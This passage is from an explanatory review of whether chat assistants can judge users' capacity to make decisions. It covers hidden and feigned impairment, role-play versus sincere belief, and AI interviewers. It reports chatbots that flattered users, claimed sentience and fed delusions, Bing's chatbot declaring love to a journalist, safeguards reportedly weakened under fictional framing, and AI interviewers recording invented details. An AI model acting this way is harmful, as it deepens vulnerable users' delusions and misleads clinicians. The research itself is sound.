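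The uniform patients also made the AI interviewer look worse at judging severity. It assigned the correct severity band to 42 to 61% of the patients based on real answers, but to only 20 to 26% of those given just a severity. The models playing patients tended to exaggerate their instructions. When told to play someone with mild depression, they produced a median total score of 12, above the mild band's limit of 9.

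A similar problem could affect tests of how chatbots handle impaired users, though the study did not examine capacity. If researchers tell a model to play "a person with moderate dementia", it may sound confused in every message. A real person with dementia might discuss the garden sensibly, describe their anticoagulant correctly and then forget that they took it an hour ago. A chatbot could pass a test with the simulated user but fail to notice the real person's impairment. Using real symptom profiles in the interviews restored half to two thirds of the missing variation, so basing the simulated user on a real person's pattern of abilities would probably help.

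*Psychological support for depression and anxiety across chronic illness contexts*, from October 2026, tested three chatbots with 20 standardised messages from simulated patients and judged only the first reply to each. This method makes the chatbots easy to compare, but it can't show how they respond when a user hides something and reveals it later in the conversation.

### Why people hide an impairment

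People who hide an impairment often have more at stake than people who feign one to a chatbot. A man with early dementia may fear that he will lose his driving licence or that his daughter will take over his bank account. A woman who hears voices may not want an assistant to alarm her family. Someone who just wants an answer without a lecture may ask how to remortgage the house and not mention last month's manic episode.

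People withhold things from doctors for similar reasons. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) uses data from two online surveys from 2015, one of 2,011 American adults with an average age of 36 and the other of 2,499 aged 50 or over. In the younger sample, 81% said they had avoided telling a clinician at least one of seven kinds of information, compared with 61% in the older sample.

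| What people had hidden from a clinician | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Not understanding instructions | 32% | 24% |
| Not taking a prescribed medicine as instructed | 23% | 18% |

The second row bears most directly on capacity, because a patient who hides a failure to understand may seem to have given informed consent. People most often said they hid things because they did not want to be lectured or judged, did not want to hear how harmful their behaviour was, or felt embarrassed.

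Their 2019 paper, *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, used the same surveys to study people who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault. Of these, 48% in the younger sample and 40% in the older one had kept at least one of these experiences from a clinician. Their reasons included embarrassment, and many also wanted to keep the information out of their medical record or avoid a difficult next step, such as taking antidepressants.

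Survey respondents reported whether they had ever withheld something, so the results do not show how often patients do so in a single appointment. The surveys also did not cover chatbots. People may find it less embarrassing to type a secret to a machine than to tell a doctor they will see again. But users have some of the same reasons to withhold information if a chat service stores conversations or can alert a relative.

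A model can also misjudge users who leave out information. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk*, the model tended to underrate the severity of symptoms that patients did not report in open-ended interviews. Those patients were not necessarily hiding their symptoms, but a user who did hide them would leave an assistant with the same missing information.

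### Playing down problems and rehearsing answers

A user can conceal impairment without telling an outright lie. Someone who got lost driving home may write that they "took the scenic route", and someone who has stopped paying bills may say they are "a bit behind on the post". Both statements may be true, and healthy people say the same things.

Some people with Alzheimer's disease pretend to know an answer to keep up appearances. Matsushita, Yatabe and colleagues (2018), in *Are saving appearance responses typical communication patterns in Alzheimer's disease?*, write that such responses often lead carers and medical staff to underestimate how severe the dementia is. For example, a person who is asked what month it is might laugh and say that every month is the same once you retire. Some of these replies may be habit rather than deliberate deception, but the listener still can't tell whether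 the person knows the month.

Social skills can help people with Alzheimer's disease seem well. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* cites evidence of their "strikingly preserved social sensitivity", and *Heightened emotion processing as a compensatory mechanism in persons with Alzheimer's disease* reports that they can still recognise emotions and interact successfully with others. *Methods to Enhance Verbal Communication between Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease* reports that their grammar can also stay intact until the disease is advanced, even as what they say becomes vaguer.

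Suppose an assistant explains the risks of stopping an anticoagulant and the user replies, "Thank you, that's ever so clear, I'll do that then." The reply does not show what the user has understood, or even what they plan to do, so the assistant should not count its politeness or fluency as evidence of understanding.

Other users prepare their answers. A person who has been through several assessments may know that doctors ask about the date, sleep and the risks of refusing treatment. Someone who is manic and sleeping two hours a night can type "eight hours". A user can also look up the four abilities that capacity assessments test and write an answer that appears to show each one.

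Preparation is not always deceptive. A woman who reads a leaflet three times so that she can explain her tablets may now understand them, which is all that the first ability, understanding, requires. Rehearsal is a bigger problem for assessing appreciation. A man who thinks his diagnosis is a mistake can learn to write "I accept that I have schizophrenia" because he has noticed that doctors treat him better when he says it.

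### Claims of professional training

A user may also say, "I'm a nurse, so you can skip the warnings." This claim is easy to make, and while some who make it are nurses, others have found that a professional title gets a more direct answer.

In a hospital, colleagues know who the nurses are, and employers check their registration. Britain's registers of doctors and nurses are public, so an assistant with web access could confirm that a nurse with a particular name exists, but not that the user is that nurse. Technical vocabulary is only weak evidence that a user is a clinician, because patients with long illnesses often learn it and anyone can copy it from a leaflet.

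A user who truthfully claims medical expertise may still lack decision-making capacity. A pharmacist in a manic episode may know exactly how lithium works and still be certain that they no longer need it. Their training is evidence that they understand the drug, but not that they appreciate their own illness or can weigh the choice that day. Skipping the explanation because a user claims expertise also removes one of the few chances to find out whether they misunderstand something.

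A false claim of training does not show that a user lacks capacity. It suggests that the user wanted the answer badly enough to lie, which many people with capacity would do.

### An AI interviewer that tracks suspicion

In January 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to build an interviewer that adapts to dishonest patients (*Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake*). They used transcripts of real interviews to create 377 simulated sessions. In each, one model played a patient who was frank, concealed symptoms or exaggerated them, depending on the topic. Another model interviewed the patient and kept a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score passed a threshold, the interviewer asked further questions to check the patient's story. A third model had chosen the questionnaires, and a fourth made the diagnosis.

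The researchers compared this system with one whose interviewer worked through a fixed list of questions. Reported accuracy rose from 50.3% to 76.2% in judging the severity of the patient's condition, and from 79.9% to 86.8% in identifying the condition. Suspicion may not explain all of the gain, because the system's interviewer also reasoned about its next question and tried to build trust.

The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Overall accuracy on severity seems to be about 67%, judging by the paper's separate results for mild, moderate and severe cases. The system recognised only two of the eight severe cases and only 41% of the healthy patients. Zhang and colleagues defend the low figure for healthy patients as appropriate caution, but in a general chat service, where most users are presumably well, it would mean a lot of misplaced concern.

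They also asked psychiatrists, counsellors and students to rate how honest the patients seemed in short excerpts. The system's suspicion scores correlated only weakly with these ratings (0.29, not statistically significant). But when the researchers divided the ratings into reliable and unreliable, a randomly chosen unreliable excerpt had a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen reliable one about 94.5% of the time. The system may be better at spotting reports that raters distrust than at judging degrees of doubt. However, raters can be wrong about who is lying, and these raters saw only short passages.

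A harder problem is that the simulated patients were designed to show signs of deception: under stress, they became more evasive and contradicted themselves more often. A real person who has hidden memory problems from their family for two years may be calm and practiced at it. The study is a good reason to test interviewers on dishonest patients as well as frank ones, but it is weak evidence that an assistant could detect an impairment that a real person is hiding.

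### Success is better evidence than failure

If someone completes a hard task without help, they probably have the ability it requires, because people can't choose to succeed at a task that is beyond them. Failure is harder to interpret, since the person may lack the ability, or may be bored, distracted or pretending to be unable to do it.

Shelley-Tremblay and colleagues recorded the brain activity of students who either did their best on a word memory task or feigned a mild brain injury, with $20 gift cards for the best fakers. They measured the P300, an electrical response that appears about 300 milliseconds after a person recognises something. The response was the same size in both groups when students answered correctly, but smaller in the feigners when they answered incorrectly. Correct answers seem to have reflected the same recognition in both groups, while wrong answers had different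 causes.

Suppose that 90% of people with a certain ability can complete a task, and 5% of people without it can too. The likelihood ratios below are for lacking the ability.

| Who does the task | Likelihood ratio after success | Likelihood ratio after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone tries their best, alone | 0.06 | 9.5 |
| 30% of people with the ability fail on purpose | 0.08 | 2.6 |
| Half of people without the ability get the answer from someone else | 0.58 | 4.8 |

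If a user might be feigning impairment, failure at a task is much weaker evidence that they are impaired, but success is almost as strong evidence of ability as before. Outside help mainly weakens success as evidence, so it matters whether the user succeeded unaided, which an assistant can rarely be sure of.

The task also has to be hard to pass by luck. One correct answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, because a guess would be right about half the time. Passing shows only that the user has the ability the task tests. EVR, the accountant with frontal lobe damage, for example, passed many hard tests but still could not do his job.

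A long run of wrong answers can be an exception, as it was for the theft suspect with the coins. He answered wrongly so consistently that he showed he could add them up, but this did not show that he could make any particular decision about his life.

An assistant doesn't always have to work out whether a user's confusion is real. If a user writes "I don't understand any of this" about their anticoagulant, the assistant can explain the tablets again in simpler words. That may help a user who is confused, and it does little harm if the user was only testing the chatbot.

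## Role-play, fiction and whether a statement is meant

A user who is telling a story can also write something untrue without deceiving anyone. A fictional frame, such as "Once upon a time" or a request to play a character, signals that what someone says belongs to a story, a role or a hypothetical and not to their own life. But people put real experiences into stories, and some lose track of whether an exchange is a story.

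### One message, four readings

Suppose a user writes: "Write the next scene. Edith knows the neighbours send her messages through the radio, so tonight she moves her bed to the back room."

| Reading | Who might be writing | What it suggests about the user's own capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A line in a story | A novelist on chapter six | Nothing |
| A disguised disclosure | A woman who has started to hear her name on the radio and wants to see how someone reacts | Some reason for concern, though she may still doubt what she hears |
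| A sincere belief | Edith herself, who writes in the third person and wants a record of events | More reason for concern, if the belief affects a decision she has to make |
| A pretext | A psychology student who needs an invented case history and expects the assistant to refuse coursework | Nothing, since the student is hiding a purpose and not a state of mind |

The words are the same in every row, so the assistant can't tell the cases apart from the message alone. If it mistakes the novelist for Edith, it doubts a healthy person's sense of reality. The opposite mistake leads it to help Edith plan the next night.

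Even if Edith's belief is sincere, it would cast doubt only on her capacity to make decisions it affects, such as whether to keep taking her anticoagulant if she thinks the messages warn her against it.

### How a clinician tells them apart

A patient at a clinic who mentions getting messages from the radio is normally talking about their own life, because that is what appointments are for. People use a chat service to write novels and make jokes as well as to describe symptoms, so the same statement there may not be about the user.

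A clinician can then find out how convinced the person is, how much the belief shapes their behaviour and how much it distresses them. Delusions vary in all three, though psychiatrists define them as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. The clinician might suggest that a cheap radio can pick up a neighbour's CB set, and see whether Edith looks relieved or explains why that is impossible. They might also ask her sister whether the bed has really moved.

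Beliefs like Edith's are familiar to psychiatrists. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says it is not uncommon for people to have delusions that a radio or television is talking to them. He can credibly tell such a patient that a television only works one way, but a chatbot does reply, which makes a belief about it harder to correct. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* notes that a chatbot's responsive language invites people to see intentions behind it.

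A person's actions outside the chat can be the clearest sign that they mean what they write. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old ChatGPT user who went to a beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a writer called Aven. Nobody came. A conversation about meeting Aven at sunset could have been fiction, but people do not usually go to a beach to meet a character they know they invented.

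Medical history helps too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who used a chatbot to interpret his experiences with a psychedelic drug. The chatbot presented his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening. Someone reading only the chat might have taken it for religious searching, but his doctors also knew about the drug and his disrupted sleep.

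### When only one side is playing

The opposite mistake is to treat an exchange as a game when the user believes it. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, compare chatbots with improvising actors, who accept whatever a partner offers and add to it. Human improvisers also create tension. One playing Edith's neighbour might ask, "What radio?" Chatbots tend to validate the user at every step, so a chatbot might invent another message. In most of the cases Roine and colleagues studied, users did not experience the conversation as role-play.

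One of their cases is the two-hour conversation that the journalist Kevin Roose had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. When he asked who had trained it, the chatbot named Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples. It also gave their surnames when he asked for them. Later he told it that he trusted and liked it, and it declared its love for him. He tried to change the subject, but the chatbot only went back to sounding like a search engine when he asked for help buying a rake.

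Roine and colleagues cannot tell whether Roose thought of the conversation as role-play, but it left him deeply unsettled. Players of live role-playing games call this "bleed", meaning that feelings from the game spill over into life outside it. A user can know that a story is invented and still be upset by it, so an assistant might need to ask more than "Do you know this is fiction?"

In *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) suggest that a chatbot may stay inside a user's frame because it copies the user's language, produces content tailored to them and agrees without checking their claims against reality. This explanation still needs testing.

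### The delusional spirals study

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on users who believed what a chatbot told them. It examines 391,562 messages from 19 people. The users or their relatives had reported that the chats caused psychological harm.

The researchers collected some logs through a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 and got others from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. They left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases and confirmed real-life events that the users described, and many participants gave interviews that matched their logs.

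The team read samples of the chats and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. A Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the relevant codes. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm required a 9.

The rules for delusional messages excluded stories and jokes, as did the rules in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a paper by some of the same researchers. They also excluded sexual role-play, unless the user expressed a delusion in it, such as that the chatbot was sentient. But the code for romantic interest included role-play, so the finding that 15 of the 19 users expressed it at least five times does not show how many meant it.

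To check the model, human raters judged 560 messages, each for one code. The model agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time (kappa 0.57), but it had already flagged half of these messages. Among the 280 chosen at random, it flagged 49, and the raters agreed with only 19 of those flags. The check on users' delusional thinking covered 20 messages. Its results match the rates in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence of the model's accuracy.

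The model also received only the three messages before the one it was classifying. If a user had written "let's pretend" 50 messages earlier, the model could have misclassified a character's line as the user's belief. The raters saw the same three messages, so their agreement with the model does not rule out this mistake. The researchers revised their instructions many times to help the model separate role-play from sincere statements. For the two most sensitive codes, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 as expressing suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, but only 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts towards other people.

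With those limits, the main results were as follows:

- On average, 15.5% of a user's messages showed delusional thinking.
- The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages.
- More than 70% of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, for example by praising the user or calling their ideas historic.
- After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages.
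- When users expressed suicidal thoughts or a wish to self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help in 56.4% of cases.

Romantic messages are correlated with longer conversations, but the reason is unclear. The messages may keep people talking, or the people who talk longest may become attached.

At least five of the 19 case summaries involve fiction or role-play. One user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot, grew attached to a recurring character and developed romantic feelings after the chatbot produced love letters. Another wrote stories about cosmology and came to identify the chatbot with a mystical being from the texts. A third started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A user's statement that "it's a story" may be true at first but no longer true a month later, so an assistant can't keep relying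 on an early answer. Other logs began with physics, inventions or mental health rather than fiction.

Moore and colleagues knew from outside the transcripts that these chats had ended badly, which an assistant in the middle of a conversation does not know. Someone who enjoys science fiction role-play might send many of the same messages, and the study had no comparison group of such people. Without one, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for talk of "awakening" or love for a chatbot. The researchers warn that their codes describe what happened in these logs and cannot be used to identify delusional conversations. They also had no official diagnoses and did not assess anyone's decision-making capacity.

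Where the model was known, most messages involved GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *DelusionEval (2026)* tested newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from 18 users' transcripts, and the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of these spirals.

### How common role-play is

The 19 logs can't show how often role-play goes wrong, because the researchers looked for people it had harmed. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians (2026)*. Many cases presumably go unreported, but Torous says his clinic did not get the large number of patients that news coverage had led him to expect.

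Fiction, by contrast, is common. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models through a free website between April 2023 and May 2024. Of 573,453 conversations in English, 34% involved fiction, a category that included role-play, fan fiction and erotica. The share fell to 7.1% when the researchers counted only one conversation per user, because 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

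The 34% figure better describes a random conversation on that site, while the 7.1% figure better describes a typical user's conversation. Neither describes chatbots in general. People could use the site without an account, which may have attracted users who wanted to write explicit material. The classifier also read only the first three exchanges, so it would have missed any story that began later.

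The figures are far lower on Claude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sampled about 4.46 million conversations for a report published in 2025. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), companionship and role-play together made up 0.5% of these conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play made up less than 0.1%. Claude's training discourages romantic role-play, which may partly explain the low numbers. The 0.5% leaves out conversations in which people ask for a short story without playing a part in it.

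These differences matter when an assistant decides how suspicious to be. Suppose 1,000 users ask for a scene about someone like Edith, and ten of them share her belief. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 107 people, 99 of whom were only writing fiction. These rates are invented, but when sincere believers are rare, false alarms will outnumber real cases unless the check is very accurate.

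### What people use fiction for

Writers need characters who are wrong about the world. A novelist can't write Edith convincingly if the assistant keeps making her realise she is wrong about radios. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance (2026)*, Reddit users describe Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, as a partner that contributes ideas and helps with writer's block. One asked whether other people ever worry about a character in a show and "just put them through therapy".

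People who use an assistant for fiction can also seem forgetful to one that is watching for memory problems. One WildChat user returned to the same time-travel story about a news editor, Meredith Lexington, in more than 30 similar conversations. Forgetting would be an obvious possibility if someone asked about their anticoagulant 30 times, but Gupta and colleagues argue that many people who repeat a story do so because they enjoy the variations.

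Some people role-play to test limits or deal with feelings. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation (2026)* divides young people's use of Character.AI into creative, boundary-testing and emotionally grounded play. One user sometimes went to the characters to "rant and vent" and sometimes "created chaos with them".

Fiction can also make a painful subject easier to approach. Therapists who work with children use puppets and stories partly for this reason. Among the donated chats in *The Rise of AI Companions (2025)*, one user played a strict parent whose child, played by the chatbot, defied them. Another asked for help to overcome timidness and carry on a legacy during a conflict. The first user may have been rehearsing an argument with a real teenager, remembering their own father or having fun. The second may have been describing their own shyness or speaking as a character, such as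 a prince.

A user who talks about their own fear through a character may stop if the assistant insists on talking about the user directly. The user has chosen how much to reveal, and choosing a story is not a sign that they can't make decisions.

### What an assistant can do

The assistant could finish the scene, then step outside the story and ask, "Is any of this close to something happening to you?" This works best with a sincere believer like Edith, who has no reason to hide her belief and may well reply that it is happening every night. But the novelist, the student and the frightened woman could all reply "No, it's just a story", so that answer does little to distinguish them. The question also interrupts people who are writing happily, and some will find it insulting.

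A user who believes in the character may not accept that the question comes from outside the story. Some participants in the spirals study devised rituals to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot and worried that somebody would erase it. To them, a sudden change of voice might look like interference by the company. Users may also lose insight into their condition. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use (2026)* found loss of insight in 40.5% of 185 accounts. Relatives, partners and other people who knew the user gave 90 of the 185 accounts, and an assistant that questions only the user would not hear from them.

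The assistant could also watch for details from the user's own life. If Edith takes the same tablets as the user, lives on the same street and has a sister with the same name as the user's sister, the story may be a disclosure. But writers often borrow from their own lives. Suppose 60% of people who disguise their own experience leave in a recognisable detail, and 30% of ordinary writers do the same. Finding such a detail would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, and would raise a 1% chance of disclosure to only about 2%. The assistant would also miss anyone who changed the names, and it can recognise personal details only if the user has mentioned them before.

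The assistant can also consider what effect its answer would have in real life, however the request is framed. A scene in which Edith moves her bed is harmless under all four readings. If a scene has her doctor give an exact schedule for coming off a medicine, a reader who takes that medicine could follow it. The assistant can describe the doctor's worried face and leave out the doses. Court complaints allege that chatbots' safeguards have weakened when users presented requests as fiction. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) found that models in simulated conversations responded less safely when users implied delusional beliefs and harmful plans than when they stated them.

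An assistant that judges the answer this way often does not need to know who is writing. It can save its questions for cases where the user's answer would change its reply. One drawback is that honest writers sometimes lose accurate detail that their story needs.

This approach also misses harm that comes from the belief itself. Many of the messages in the spirals study contained no dangerous instructions but told people that they were chosen, or that the chatbot loved them. If Edith is real, a well-written scene in which the neighbours confess to sending the messages could do more damage than a factual error about her tablets. Google said in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini to "gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact", according to Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking*. That could help a real Edith, but if she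 is a novelist's character, the neighbours' messages are a fact within the story.

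## Whether careful questioning can make up for missing evidence

An assistant that cannot see or examine a user can still ask questions, which is largely how clinicians assess capacity. The assessment tool researchers use most is an interview, and an assistant that could conduct it well in writing might recover some of the missing evidence.

### The MacCAT-T interview

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T) tests the four abilities in about 15 to 20 minutes. *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging* (Mather, Ece and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 recent articles that measured this ability in people aged 45 or over. The MacCAT-T appeared in 22 of them, more than any other tool.

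The interviewer explains the patient's condition, the proposed treatment, and its benefits and risks, then asks the patient to repeat this in their own words. The interviewer next asks whether the patient thinks the diagnosis applies to them and the treatment could help, then how they are comparing the options and what each would mean for their everyday life. Finally, the patient states a choice.

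Each item scores 2 for an adequate answer, 1 for a partial one and 0 for an inadequate one. The maximum is 6 for understanding, 4 for appreciation, 8 for reasoning and 2 for expressing a choice. Di Fazio and colleagues note that the manual gives no overall score and no pass mark. A patient could do well on three parts and still lack capacity because they don't believe they are ill.

The interview is promising for chat because raters can score it without being in the room. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013) tested it on 39 psychiatric inpatients in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*. Three psychiatrists each interviewed 13 patients and scored the other 26 from recordings. Their agreement on the four abilities ranged from 0.96 to 1, where 1 is perfect. According to *BioPsychoSocial Assessment Tools for the Elderly*, agreement in the original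 American study was lowest for appreciation, at 0.87.

However, the Greek recordings preserved patients' voices, and a psychiatrist had chosen the follow-up questions. The researchers also left out anyone too disorganised to interview. Bilanakis and colleagues add that clinicians use a clinical interview and medical records, as well as the scores, to judge capacity.

The interview also works without visual contact. Trained researchers in Germany conducted it by telephone for *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*.

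Some parts of the interview reveal more than others. In *Anxiety Impacts Consent Capacity to Treatment in Alzheimer's Disease*, 76 people with the disease averaged 1.8 out of 2 for stating a choice but 0.7 out of 2 for understanding benefits and risks. An assistant that asked only "Are you sure?" would therefore learn very little about the user's capacity.

The interview can also miss problems that are mainly emotional. *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* criticises the MacCAT-T for defining all four abilities mainly in intellectual terms. A person in despair might explain the facts accurately and give coherent reasons for refusing treatment.

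### A text version for stopping an anticoagulant

The interviewer has to choose which facts to test, and this choice affects the result. For *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* (2025), Karneboge, von Boehn and Haberstroh asked specialists to choose the most important facts about two new Alzheimer's drugs. For one drug, lecanemab, the specialists had to pick two risks from a list of 21. Severe bleeding in the brain, which affected 0.7% of patients on the drug and 0.1% on placebo, got 12% support in the first round and none in the second. A patient could therefore score full marks without mentioning it, which is why the researchers assume that a doctor will explain all the risks first.

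For someone who wants to stop an anticoagulant, an assistant could begin with an explanation like this:

"An irregular heartbeat can let a clot form in the heart. If the clot travels to the brain, it causes a stroke. Your tablets make that less likely, but they make bleeding more likely, and some bleeds are serious. You could carry on, ask about a different medicine, or stop. It's safest to talk to your doctor before you stop, because the protection wears off within days."

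It could then ask the questions below, one at a time.

| Ability tested | Question | What the assistant can score | What it needs outside facts to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | "Could you tell me in your own words what the tablets do, and what might happen if you stop?" | Whether the answer covers strokes and bleeding correctly | Which medicine the user takes, and which other conditions change the risks |
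| Appreciation | "Do you think that applies to you? Why, or why not?" | Whether the user accepts a personal risk, and the reason they give | Whether the reason is true |
| Reasoning: comparison | "What makes stopping seem better than carrying on?" | Whether the user compares the options | Whether the reasons fit the user's long-held values |
| Reasoning: consequences | "How would stopping change an ordinary week? How would a stroke change it?" | Whether the user can work out effects that the explanation didn't mention | Whether the effects are realistic, for example if nobody at home could provide care |
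| Expressing a choice | "What would you like to do?" | Whether the choice is clear and follows from the reasons | Whether someone is pressing the user |
| Stability | The first and last questions again, the next day | Whether the answers have changed | What happened in between, and whether the user reread the chat |

Suppose the user replies, "They thin my blood so I don't have a stroke, but I bruise like a peach." The assistant can credit the user with understanding that the medication is meant to prevent a stroke. It should then ask about serious bleeding, because a bruise is a mild example of bleeding.

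Appreciation is harder to score. The user may write, "I don't need them now, because my heartbeat went back to normal in March." This could be denial or an accurate report of a successful procedure. Even if the report is accurate, the risk of stroke may remain, and the user may never have heard this. The assistant can explain that a normal rhythm does not always remove the risk, but only the user's doctor can check what happened in March and what it means for the user.

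One advantage of asking about an ordinary week is that the user can't copy the answer from the explanation. A carpenter might write that he could go back to using chisels without worrying, but that after a stroke he might never hold one again. This answer would be good evidence of reasoning if he wrote it without help.

An assistant can also ask everyone the same questions in the same way. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a 2026 guide for researchers, recommends preset questions because they should reduce differences between assessors. It also suggests not interviewing people with dementia in the late afternoon or evening, when symptoms can worsen. An assistant that receives timestamps could offer to continue in the morning.

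### Teach-back

In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain the advice in their own words and corrects anything they missed. Its main purpose is to check whether the clinician explained things clearly. The understanding part of the MacCAT-T works in much the same way but is scored, and the scores give some idea of how well a restatement can distinguish one group from another.

*Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* (Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 patients with 30 people who had no signs of dementia. The patients averaged 5.08 out of 6 for understanding, and the comparison group averaged 5.50. This difference was statistically significant after adjustment for age, sex and education, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other three abilities.

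If the scores followed bell curves, a cut-off midway between the averages would flag about 64% of the patients and 36% of the healthy group. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for early Alzheimer's disease. This estimate is rough because many scores were probably close to the maximum, and it does not measure how well restatement detects incapacity. The best comparison for capacity is the Aid to Capacity Evaluation, which has a likelihood ratio of 8.5 for a positive result. However, people carried out those assessments, not chatbots.

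An assistant can check a user's restatement against its own explanation, but it can't tell whether the user scrolled up to find the answer. It can make copying less useful by asking the user to apply the explanation instead, such as by saying what they would do if they hit their head while taking the tablets.

When a user answers a question wrongly, explaining again may help. Vossberg and colleagues describe an earlier study of people with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment in which hearing the explanation again was associated with better understanding. In their own study, showing patients a brain scan, a diagram and the medicine box did not significantly improve scores, but only half the patients saw these aids. A user who understands after a second explanation has shown the ability to understand with support, which counts under the Mental Capacity Act.

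### Typed memory tests

An assistant could also ask a user to remember ten words, repeat numbers backwards or name as many animals as possible in a minute. It can easily mark the answers, but to interpret them it needs outside facts, such as how fast the person normally types, how much schooling they had and whether anyone helped. Validity tests, which check for poor effort or feigning, also have problems in chat.

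If 5% of a group of older users have dementia, a low score on the self-completed Test Your Memory questionnaire raises a user's probability of having dementia to about 13%, and a good score lowers it to about 0.5%. A good score is therefore quite reassuring about dementia if the user completed the test alone.

Careful questioning reveals much less about some of the abilities needed for capacity than about others. Among Vossberg and colleagues' patients, those who named more animals also tended to score higher for understanding (correlation 0.61). But none of the word or number recall tests correlated significantly with appreciation or reasoning. Appreciation correlated significantly only with a timed task of joining numbered points, and reasoning only with copying geometric figures. An ordinary text chat can't include either task. The study was small and examined 32 correlations, so one or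 two may have looked significant by chance.

Few existing tests of healthcare decision-making would transfer easily to chat. In the review by Mather and colleagues, 79% of the tests were done in person and only 16% used technology such as a computer or tablet. Some of the tests that people complete alone ask how confident they feel about making decisions, so someone in a manic episode might score very well.

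### AI interviewers

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can question real patients comes from general medicine. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in October, tested Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent appointments completed a text chat with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers and invited corrections, then suggested possible diagnoses.

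AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who later saw a clinician, and its first suggestion was right for 55. Doctors established the final diagnoses from the records eight weeks later. A doctor watched every chat by screen-sharing and never had to stop one for safety reasons. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers reported one hallucination and five cases that needed clinical clarification.

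Conversations with two other patients brought out important information that was missing from their bookings. One patient's real concern related to pregnancy and the other's to mental health. The study excluded both concerns, so the patients had to leave.

The study included few of the people whose capacity would be most in doubt. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, patients needed a laptop or desktop computer, and participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. Supervisors noticed that older people often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medicines to list. AMIE's task was to suggest diagnoses, not to judge whether someone can make a decision.

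Psychiatric interviewing is closer to assessing capacity, and the results are weaker. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, through practice interviews with simulated patients (*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*). Psychiatrists then played 60 patients, each of whom talked to both the trained model and the original. The psychiatrists held back important facts until the model earned their trust or asked the right questions.

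| Result | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| Confirming that the patient had understood, out of 5 | 2.08 | 2.69 |
| Median number of messages from the model | 8 | 60 |
| At least one critical question left out, with simulated patients | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Failure to recommend urgent enough care, in 256 deliberately difficult simulations | 30.5% | 12.9% |

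Training clearly helped, but even the trained model scored below 3 out of 5 ("satisfactory") for confirming that patients had understood, which is the main purpose of teach-back. It also sometimes failed to recommend urgent care, most notably when a patient hid a crisis behind an ordinary physical complaint. A larger model might do better, and the study did not compare either model with a psychiatrist conducting the same interviews.

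The trained model typically needed 16 messages with simulated patients, compared with 60 when psychiatrists played the patients. Tests with simulated users may therefore underestimate how much questioning a real person would face. Sixty messages might be reasonable before a psychiatric appointment, but few people would expect that many after asking about a tablet.

Inaccurate notes could also mislead a later assessor. Independent psychiatrists found invented details in one of the trained model's 60 interviews and five of the original's. Their definition of invented details included recording that a patient had denied a symptom nobody had discussed. In a capacity assessment, a false note such as "user understands the risk of stroke" could do real harm.

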